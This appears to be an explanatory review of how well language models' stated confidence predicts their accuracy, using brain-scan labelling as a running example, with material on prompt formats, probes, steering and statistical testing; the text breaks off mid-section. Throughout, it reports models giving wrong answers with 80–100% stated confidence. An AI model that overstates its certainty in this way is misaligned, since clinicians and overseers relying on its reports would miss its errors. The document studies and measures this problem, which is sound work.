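# Does the Stated Confidence of Language-Model Agents Predict Their Accuracy on Expert Judgements?

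## What stated confidence is and what it should predict

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a large language model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Research papers usually call it verbalised confidence. Organisations that use these models for professional work would like to accept high-confidence answers and pass the others to a human expert, a step known as deferral. Whether they can do so depends on how well stated confidence predicts accuracy, which varies a great deal between tasks.

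Suppose a hospital's system labels a brain scan "tumour visible, 90% confident". A radiologist might take this to mean that about nine in ten of the system's 90% answers are right, or, more weakly, that this label is more likely to be right than one marked 70%. To justify either reading, someone must have counted how often the system was right at different confidence levels on other scans, with the same instructions and similar patients.

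Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested a case very close to this one. They showed six small, freely downloadable models 4,032 slices from the brain scans of 250 people, asked questions such as whether a tumour was visible and on which side it lay, and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong but given with at least 80% confidence. The most accurate model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, got 33% of its answers wrong and gave nearly all of those wrong answers with at least 80% confidence. Sending a radiologist only the answers with confidence below 80% would have caught almost none of its errors. Larger models may well do better, but a hospital would have to run the same kind of test to find out.

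Any such check needs a reference standard, which is the label, expert verdict or later outcome that decides whether an answer counts as right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used existing expert outlines of the tumours, and counted a slice as showing a tumour if the outline covered at least 25 voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan). With a different cut-off, some right answers would count as wrong, and the measured quality of the confidence would change even though the model was the same.

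Many of the systems now in professional use are agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in several steps, usually with tools such as search or code. A scan-reading agent might fetch the patient's earlier images, run a program to measure a lesion and then write its label. The full sequence of steps is called its trajectory. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) object that a single confidence score at the end of a trajectory is too coarse and comes too late, since an early mistake has by then affected every later step. That is a good reason to report confidence during the trajectory as well, but the final score should still give the chance that the final answer is right.

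### Three signals of confidence

Stated confidence is easy to mix up with two other things that people also call a model's confidence. One is token probability. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probability is the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to ask for it or interpret it.

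The probability a model assigns to its own text measures how likely the wording is. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that a well-supported claim may get a low probability in each wording if it can be paraphrased in many ways. A false sentence can also get a high probability because each word fits the words before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The problem mostly disappears for a scan label that can only be "yes" or "no", but it is severe for a paragraph of legal analysis.

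A language model generates its stated confidence as text, by the same process as the rest of its answer. A stated "90%" need not match the model's token probabilities, and often it doesn't. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two signals on the same answers, in a test whose models included the small Mistral-7B-Instruct, and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability. It is less clear which signal deserves more trust. Published comparisons disagree, and one explanation, from *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the better signal can change with the way the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. Users often cannot choose between the two, because many commercial services do not release token probabilities.

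Models also express confidence through behaviour, by hedging with "I think" or "might", refusing to answer, or asking for more information. People read these cues whether or not they have asked for a numerical confidence rating. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the cues predict accuracy. In May 2026, the study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each once in full and once with a key detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the others as though nothing were missing. Across both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 on AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing would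 score 0.5.

Words are also vaguer than percentages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies of human speakers and listeners in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

A model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another. In the brain-scan audit, Gemma 4 12B was the best of the six at declining to answer when the image contained no brain, but it also had the highest average confidence on its wrong answers, 97%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from 19 models that were judging whether a face was real. The explanations contained essentially no expressions of doubt, even when they came from models whose stated percentages were informative. Evidence about hedging or token probability is therefore of little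 use in judging whether a hospital can rely on a model's statement that it is "90% confident".

### Calibration and discrimination

"Reliable" can mean two things here, and two imaginary systems show the difference. Each labels 100 scans and gets 80 of them right.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. The constant system gives every answer 80% confidence, and exactly 80% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it reads 100 scans and gets 20 wrong, and a radiologist has time to check 20 of them. Because every scan has the same stated confidence, she can only pick at random, and she can expect to find about four of the 20 errors.

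The ranking system assigns 99% confidence to each of its 80 right answers and 95% to each of its 20 wrong ones. Its average stated confidence is 98.2% and its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident by 18.2 percentage points. Its percentages are poor estimates of accuracy, since every answer it marks 95% is wrong. However, it has perfect discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the percentages are. A radiologist who reviews the 20 scans with the lowest confidence will therefore find all 20 errors.

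The ranking system is also easy to repair. Once the hospital has enough known outcomes, it can read 99% as "right" and 95% as "wrong". Converting stated confidence into a better probability is called recalibration. It cannot help the constant system, because every case would still have the same number afterwards. Common summary scores can miss this difference. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) observed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system which guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always says 50% has a perfect calibration score. Even the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, puts the constant system slightly ahead of the ranking one, at 0.16 against 0.18 (lower is better).

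Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful in deployment than calibration. For deciding which cases an expert should see, ranking seems more useful, at least where the user has outcomes to recalibrate with. They have a point about users without such outcomes. A radiologist can use ranking to decide which scans to open first but not when to stop, and a hospital that took the ranking system's stated 95% confidence at face value would probably check no scans.

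Real systems fit these patterns less neatly, though some come close to one or the other. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the model's average forecast was a 62% chance of success, but it solved only 10%. It still succeeded more often when its forecasts were higher, solving 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, with an AUROC of 0.71. That AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a line of proof. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure how sure it is of an answer it has already produced.

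*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) found behaviour closer to that of the constant system. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis on a five-point scale. Over 318 cases, the ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and hardly varied. They barely correlated with the dermatologists' confidence about the same photographs. Unlike the constant system, the models were also overconfident.

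### What makes a judgement expert

An expert judgement requires trained discretion. Two people with the same rulebook but different experience may reach different conclusions, and the rulebook doesn't determine who is right. Errors have serious consequences, and the right answer may not be known for months, may be expensive to establish, or may stay in dispute. A trivia question, by contrast, has an answer that anyone can look up, and a wrong reply does little harm.

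These features make stated confidence more valuable but also harder to test. Khaitan and colleagues' study shows how much work a test can take. The model worked on its problems for almost three weeks, and the team confirmed the solutions with about 13,000 lines of formal proofs that a computer could check. The audit removed 13 of the original 100 problems, including two that the model had "solved" only because the written question left out a condition. Of the 87 usable outcomes that remained, only one had a stated confidence of 90% or more. Where experts disagree among themselves, as Dolphin and Knowles's dermatologists often did, a judgement counted as right may only be one that matches a colleague's.

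Much of the research uses questions with an answer key, which make large tests cheap to run. These tests show how well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy on exam questions. Separate tests are needed to show whether the same holds when a model assesses a tumour or a contract.

### From 2022 to the present

Researchers began asking language models for confidence in earnest in 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a phrase such as "61%" or "medium". The training target was the model's actual success rate on that type of problem, and its stated confidence was moderately calibrated even on types of problem outside the training set. Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that the token probabilities of Anthropic's larger models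 were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Models could also be trained to predict which questions they would get right, though these predictions were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task. In 2023 Tian and colleagues showed that special training was not needed. Asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude for a number often gave about half the calibration error of a probability estimated from how often the model repeated the same answer. They said the purpose of these numbers was to help decide when to defer to an expert, and asking for a number became common practice. In the same year Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers clustered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that accuracy was well below them. Every method they tried performed poorly on questions that required professional knowledge.

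Later work supports both the promise and the caution. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 under a preregistered analysis plan. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, yet higher confidence was quite strongly associated with higher accuracy. Newer models can be much better calibrated, though most of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were overconfident about portraits, by as much as 29 points. Of the five they added in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence within a tenth of a point of its accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident.

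The evidence suggests that calibration depends on the task as well as the model, so GPT-5.6 Sol should not be called calibrated in general. On questions that required an agent to search for evidence, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures, the Ultra version's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 51 points. The three studies asked for confidence in different ways, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but phrasing is unlikely to explain differences that large. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a text contained fabrications, and found that the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%.

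Stated confidence can be useful at an unexpectedly low cut-off. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous texts. When it reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only a record of outcomes could show that such a low cut-off works, and model makers seldom publish such records. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no measure of calibration in any of them.

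## How a model arrives at the number it states

The user's own software controls most of the process that produces a stated confidence such as 90%. It sends the model a prompt with the case and the instructions, and requests a confidence either in that prompt or after the model has answered. The model writes its confidence as text, and a small program called a parser finds the number in the reply and stores it. A change at any of these steps can change the number that reaches the radiologist, even if the scan, the model and the answer stay the same.

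### From prompt to parsed number

The simplest format asks for the answer and the confidence together. Adapted to a brain scan, the one-turn prompt printed in *PIE* (2025) would read roughly like this:

> Is a tumour visible in this scan? Give only your answer and your confidence level (0% to 100%), with no explanation. Reply in exactly this form: {"Answer": "yes or no", "Confidence": number}

The other common format lets the model answer first and asks about confidence in a second turn. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases. For the scan, that becomes:

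> Here is a question and the answer you gave before. Question: Is a tumour visible in this scan? Your previous answer: yes. How likely is that answer to be correct? Pick one class and do not explain. The ten classes run from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

Each phrase comes with a range, so this format avoids most of the vagueness of words like "possible". It requires a second call to the model, but it can also score an answer that someone else wrote.

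In both formats, the software builds the number one token at a time, choosing either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce 85 on one run and 95 on the next.

Parsing, which extracts the stated number from a model's reply, determines which cases enter the record. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang's parser looked for a number after the label "Probability:". If it found no label, it took the first number between 0 and 1 in the reply, which happened for 331 of 19,604 scores. Replies with no usable answer or number were left out of the data. For one model on one set of questions, that was about 10% of replies, often because a long answer hit the length limit before the model reached the number. These cases are probably not typical, so a hospital should send any reply without a readable number to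 the radiologist and still count it.

### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly repeat a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) put about 3,100 questions from three public tests to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and GPT-5.2 gave its most common value, 95, on 42%. Roughly nine in ten of all the numbers were multiples of five.

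With a model that behaved like GPT-5.2, raising the confidence cut-off from 92 to 94 would change almost nothing, but raising it from 95 to 96 would send another 42% of cases to the radiologist.

Models probably favor multiples of five because people write round percentages. A model that learns to predict human text learns that "95" is far more common than "93". Dai and Wang examined token probabilities in two of the open-weight models at the point where the confidence appears. Among the leading tokens, multiples of five had 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. They didn't count numbers in the training text, so the explanation is an inference, but their experiments with unusual scales support it. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, the small model Qwen3-30B gave numbers clearly outside the range in 21%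 of replies. On a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, the models' answers bunched near the top.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, adjusted for the difficulty of the task. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands such as 80 to 90%, weighted by the number of cases in each. It also improved, falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Dai and Wang consider ECE unreliable when the stated numbers cluster this heavily. The gain is less certain than the clustering, because the study reports 78% accuracy for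 GPT-5.2 on school maths problems that much older models solve nearly every time, which suggests a fault in the marking or the prompts. Still, a hospital could easily try the shorter scale on its own cases.

The numbers cluster near the top of the scale partly because models get most test questions right, so high numbers are often appropriate. Training on human preferences may also contribute. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually show people pairs of replies and train the model towards the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that sound sure, this training will reward high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

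Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, write that preference training makes overconfidence worse, based on earlier work. They also tested models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which allows a rough check. Average stated confidence was 60% to 67% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for the assistant version. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 50% or less to 88%, but Mistral-7B hardly changed. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference training, because turning a model into an assistant involves several kinds of training, and the paper reports different starting levels for the same base model in different experiments. Preference training also doesn't seem to remove the useful information from stated confidence, since Tian and colleagues got their better-calibrated numbers from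 models that had been through it.

### Wording, timing and persona

Small changes in a prompt's wording slightly change the confidence a model states. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask two models again for their confidence in the same answers to 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a cut-off at 80%, these shifts reversed the decision to accept or defer on 4% to 9% of answers. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, though each figure rests on only eight or nine wrong answers.

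Deliberate changes in wording can move the number much further. Miao and Ungar wrote eleven versions of a request for confidence, most with an added note. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. On some questions, the same model stated confidence above 75% under one version and below 25% under another. Some reviewing agents are instructed to look for faults, which could plausibly shift their confidence in the same way.

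The timing of the request matters too. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their confidence before they had answered. They gave each model sets of ten multiple-choice science questions, from high-school to doctoral level, and asked how many of the ten it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They compared this "answer-free" method with the usual request for an answer and a confidence together, and with a quiz format in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

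| Average calibration error (ECE), in percentage points | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 23.2 | 33.2 | 27.0 |
| Ten answers, then an estimated score | 17.9 | 38.7 | 24.7 |
| Estimated score only, answers asked for separately | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.5 |

These figures are averages of the paper's results by subject and level, because its own column of averages swaps GPT-4o and Claude 3. The bottom two rows give the fairest comparison, since both use a score out of ten and differ in whether the model also answers the question in the same prompt. All three models were better calibrated when they gave the score without answering. The difference was very large for Claude 3 and modest for GPT-4o. The effect was also strong on 100 hard factual questions with no answer options. GPT-4o averaged 87% confidence and 31% accuracy when it gave its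 answer and confidence together, compared with 25% confidence and 36% accuracy when it gave them separately.

The method has two drawbacks for deferral. It makes models underconfident on easy material. On college biology, where Claude 3 got almost 90% right, its calibration error rose from 4 points to 17. The more serious drawback is that a radiologist can't use an estimate of seven out of ten to decide which three scans to check. Xu and colleagues showed that separating the two tasks improves the average level of confidence, but they did not test whether it improves the ranking of individual cases. Asking for an estimate before the attempt also doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Khaitan and colleagues collected forecasts on open mathematical problems before any attempt, and those forecasts were 51 points too high.

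Xu and colleagues also tested personas, meaning instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Estimates were higher for an "expert" and lower for a "layman", while accuracy barely changed. However, the prompt asked how many questions a third person could answer, and a sensible forecaster would give different numbers for an expert and a layman. Their test of demographic personas is stronger evidence, because it addressed the model directly ("You are a...") and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave lower estimates as women than as men, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-4o showed very little of this difference. In Dai and Wang's study, telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Personas may therefore be a smaller problem in newer models, though one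 prompt on one test is weak evidence for that.

### The same answer under different protocols

Prompts also affect the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

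The answers had an average token probability of 15% when measured after the bare question, and 73% when measured after the full prompt that had originally produced them, which included a request for confidence. Token probability's AUROC also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 in both cases, because the answers and their stated confidence did not change. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence is the better signal if they used the bare question, but that token probability is better if they used the full prompt.

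Changing the text shifted the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two signals by 0.287 on average. That difference averaged 0.304 after the bare question, so the choice of text affected calibration about as much as the choice of signal did. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text reversed which signal was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and little from where the answer began. The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

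That experiment held stated confidence fixed, so it could not test how stable stated confidence is. To test this, Kim and Kang chose the answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. The models gave different confidence to correct forms of the same answer, such as a full name and an alias. Their confidence was 11 points higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alias. The models usually wrote the standard form in their own answers, so familiarity may explain the difference.

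Correctness affected the stated confidence less than spelling did. Models gave the right answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 22% of pairs the wrong answer scored higher, and in 46% the two tied. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. A hospital that asks one small model to check another's labels in a second turn could therefore get numbers that depend more on phrasing than on the scan. The answer's content still had some effect, since confidence fell to 18% on average for answers that belonged to a different question.

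### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether its stated confidence draws on anything related to correctness. For each token, a language model computes lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. These can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to work out when confidence forms. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request for its confidence, in that order. The activations at the line break therefore could not depend on the request.

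The model's activations at the line break after its answer already contained information about the confidence it would state. When the researchers copied these activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised it, and the same swap one token later had no such effect. The researchers also blocked the position where the number appears from drawing on other parts of the text. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of the numbers, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model appears to assess its answer as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked for its confidence. The main pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before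 it answers.

The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation than just how probable the wording was. That evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate, since average token probability had a slightly higher AUROC in the same study (0.75) than stated confidence did (0.71).

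Other experiments show that a model's activations can contain much better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that the small model Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, and that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. He then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on the same questions.

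Miao and Ungar offer a geometric account of this gap, treating a set of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and a linear probe as a direction in that space. They trained one probe to predict how often the model solved a problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked only for its confidence. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation and the second 85%. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to right angles, so the direction that tracked accuracy was about as unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence as a random direction would be.

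Miao and Ungar's headline figure compares activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution with activations from one that asked only for confidence. When they measured both directions under the confidence-only prompt, by contrasting high cases with low ones, the similarity rose to 0.26. Under a prompt that asked for both confidence and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations typical of high confidence resembled those for problems the model tended to fail. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the joint prompt asked for the number first, before the model had written any reasoning, so any interference must come from the instruction to solve the problem. The result fits Xu and colleagues' finding that confidence is better calibrated when a separate prompt asks for it.

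The direction behind stated confidence also affects the number the model states. Adding a multiple of it to the activations, known as steering, moved Mistral-7B's average confidence on competition maths from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the strength and sign. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a strength for each question. ECE fell from 15 points to 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35 to 3 for Mistral-7B and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B, with each final figure averaged over 50 runs. Steering brought stated confidence closer to the model's accuracy without making the two directions more aligned. The improvement also depended on the probe, which needs questions with known outcomes. A user with access to the activations could use the probe's estimate directly as the confidence score, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did in *Calibrating LLM Judges*.

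These studies don't establish how frontier models work. Miao and Ungar tested three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and plotted the near-zero similarity for only one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The largest model in Kumaran and colleagues' study had 27 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are newer and usually reason at length before they answer, and outsiders can't inspect their activations. Their behaviour suggests that the gap varies a good deal. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 in Dai and Wang's tests, so it contained a lot of information about whether the model's answers were correct.

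### Learned text or real information?

When a model states its confidence, it may simply be writing the kind of number that usually appears in its training data where people say how sure they are. This would explain the multiples of five, the failure to adapt to a scale that starts at 60, and the effect of a cautious note in the prompt. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. For each stated confidence, the study compared the influence of training examples that resembled the question and answer with the influence of examples that resembled the expression of confidence. Models relied partly on examples that resembled only the expression of confidence, and larger models did not rely more on relevant content than smaller ones.

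The opposite reading is that the number reflects a real but noisy internal assessment. This would explain why higher confidence often goes with higher accuracy under a fixed prompt, and why Kumaran and colleagues could change the stated number by transplanting activations from another question. If models only imitated expressions of confidence, regardless of the case, AUROC would be near 0.5. It is close to that for Gemma 3 4B, but well above it for most of the larger models in these studies.

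The two readings are compatible, and the evidence favours a combination of them. The model seems to learn a small set of familiar numbers from human text, the prompt shifts which of them it uses, and an internal assessment influences its choice in each case. This would explain why stated confidence can rank answers well even when the numbers are far from the actual accuracy, and why results from one prompt may not carry over to another.

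In small models at least, stated confidence may reflect how hard the question looks more than whether the particular answer is right. Xu and colleagues got useful estimates before the models had answered, and Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe worked on activations from before the answer began. Kim and Kang's models barely distinguished a right answer from a plausible wrong one. If a scan-reading model behaved this way, its confidence would help a radiologist find the difficult scans but would not flag wrong labels on scans that look easy. A hospital can check for this without access to the model's internals by supplying a plausible wrong label in the second turn and recording how far the confidence falls.

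## How to test stated confidence against outcomes

Counting how often a system is right at each level of stated confidence takes only simple arithmetic. The harder parts of a test are choosing the cases, marking the answers and interpreting the summary scores.

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 1,000 brain scans, each from a different patient. The system states 95% confidence on 600 scans and labels 510 of them (85%) correctly. It states 85% on 300 and gets 225 right, and 60% on 100 and gets 60 right. These numbers are invented but realistic. When Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, it was also right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95% confidence.

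### Collecting and marking the answers

The test cases should resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Consecutive scans from the hospital's own recent work are better than a teaching collection, where the tumours are unusually clear. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) puts most weight on tests with patients from a different place or period than the data used to build the model. Outsiders rarely know what a language model's training data contained, so recent, unpublished cases are the safest choice. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 new questions that they wrote and kept private.

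The number of cases in each confidence band limits how precisely the test can measure accuracy there. Measuring an accuracy near 85% to within 3 percentage points takes about 540 cases. Measuring one near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370, and since this system states 60% confidence on only a tenth of its scans, the hospital would need about 3,700 scans to collect them.

Testers should fix the prompt, confidence scale, model version and sampling settings before the test, and these should match the ones used in practice. Changing the format can change what is measured. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The two sets of replies had a rank correlation of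 only 0.13, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order. Some testers lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to get steadier results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

For each case, the hospital records the answer, the confidence and whether the answer was right. Some replies will have no usable confidence, and published tests treat these in different ways:

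- Michael and colleagues dropped them, along with 54 replies that hedged with words like "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully, which left 86 of their 230 law-school logic problems.
- ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept them and scored each as a random guess with 25% confidence. They argue that dropping refusals would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. GPT-5 Nano gave no valid answer 18.7% of the time, so the choice can matter a good deal.
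- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computed accuracy from all replies but the confidence scores only from replies with a valid number. Subtracting that accuracy from the average confidence would compare two different sets of cases.

The hospital, which sends such scans to a radiologist anyway, can leave them out of the bands but should report how many there were.

Marking needs as much care as the prompt, because marking errors can look just like overconfidence. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically marked answers, and 195 had been marked correctly. The other five were correct maths answers that the software had rejected because of their formatting. They came from a group of about 50, so the marking was only 90% accurate for that type of question. If a marking rule rejects one right answer in ten, a perfectly calibrated 95% band will appear 85.5% accurate, which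 is almost exactly what the hospital sees in its top band. Before concluding that the system is overconfident, the hospital should have a second radiologist re-mark a sample of the high-confidence errors, ideally without seeing the stated confidence.

### Accuracy in each band

The next step is to group the answers by stated confidence and work out the accuracy of each group.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
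|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 81.9% to 87.6% | 10 points |
| 85% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 69.8% to 79.6% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% | 0 points |

A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows the same information with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Of the three points on the hospital's plot, the one at 60% confidence lies on the diagonal, and those at 85% and 95% lie ten percentage points below it, which indicates overconfidence. Points above the line would indicate underconfidence. Each point should have a vertical bar showing its interval, and a small bar chart underneath should show how many cases each point represents.

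The intervals show how far each accuracy could be from its long-run value simply because the sample is limited. If *q* is the accuracy in a band of *n* cases, the simplest 95% interval, which Miller recommends, is

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

This gives about ±3 points for the 600 cases at 95%, ±5 for the 300 at 85% and ±10 for the 100 at 60%.

The simple formula relies on an approximation that fails in small bands. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets all 20 answers in a band right, the formula gives 100% plus or minus nothing. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include:

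$$\frac{q+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The table uses Wilson intervals. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In a band of 600 answers, the two methods differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, so the choice matters mainly for bands with few answers.

The hospital can now be fairly sure that the system is overconfident when it states 85% or 95%, since both numbers are above the intervals for their bands. It can be much less sure that the system is well calibrated in the 60% band. Observed accuracy there matches stated confidence, but the true accuracy could easily be 52% or 68%.

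Another way to show the uncertainty is to calculate how far a perfectly calibrated system would stray from the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call the resulting ranges consistency bands. For 600 cases with a stated confidence of 95%, the range is about 93% to 97%, so chance can't explain an accuracy of 85%. Some studies use a significance test for calibration instead of the plot. Van Calster and colleagues warn that such a test can miss bad calibration in small samples and can find trivial errors statistically significant in very large ones. The test also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.

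### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of cases, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the stated confidence on case *i*, written as a fraction, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{Overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)$$

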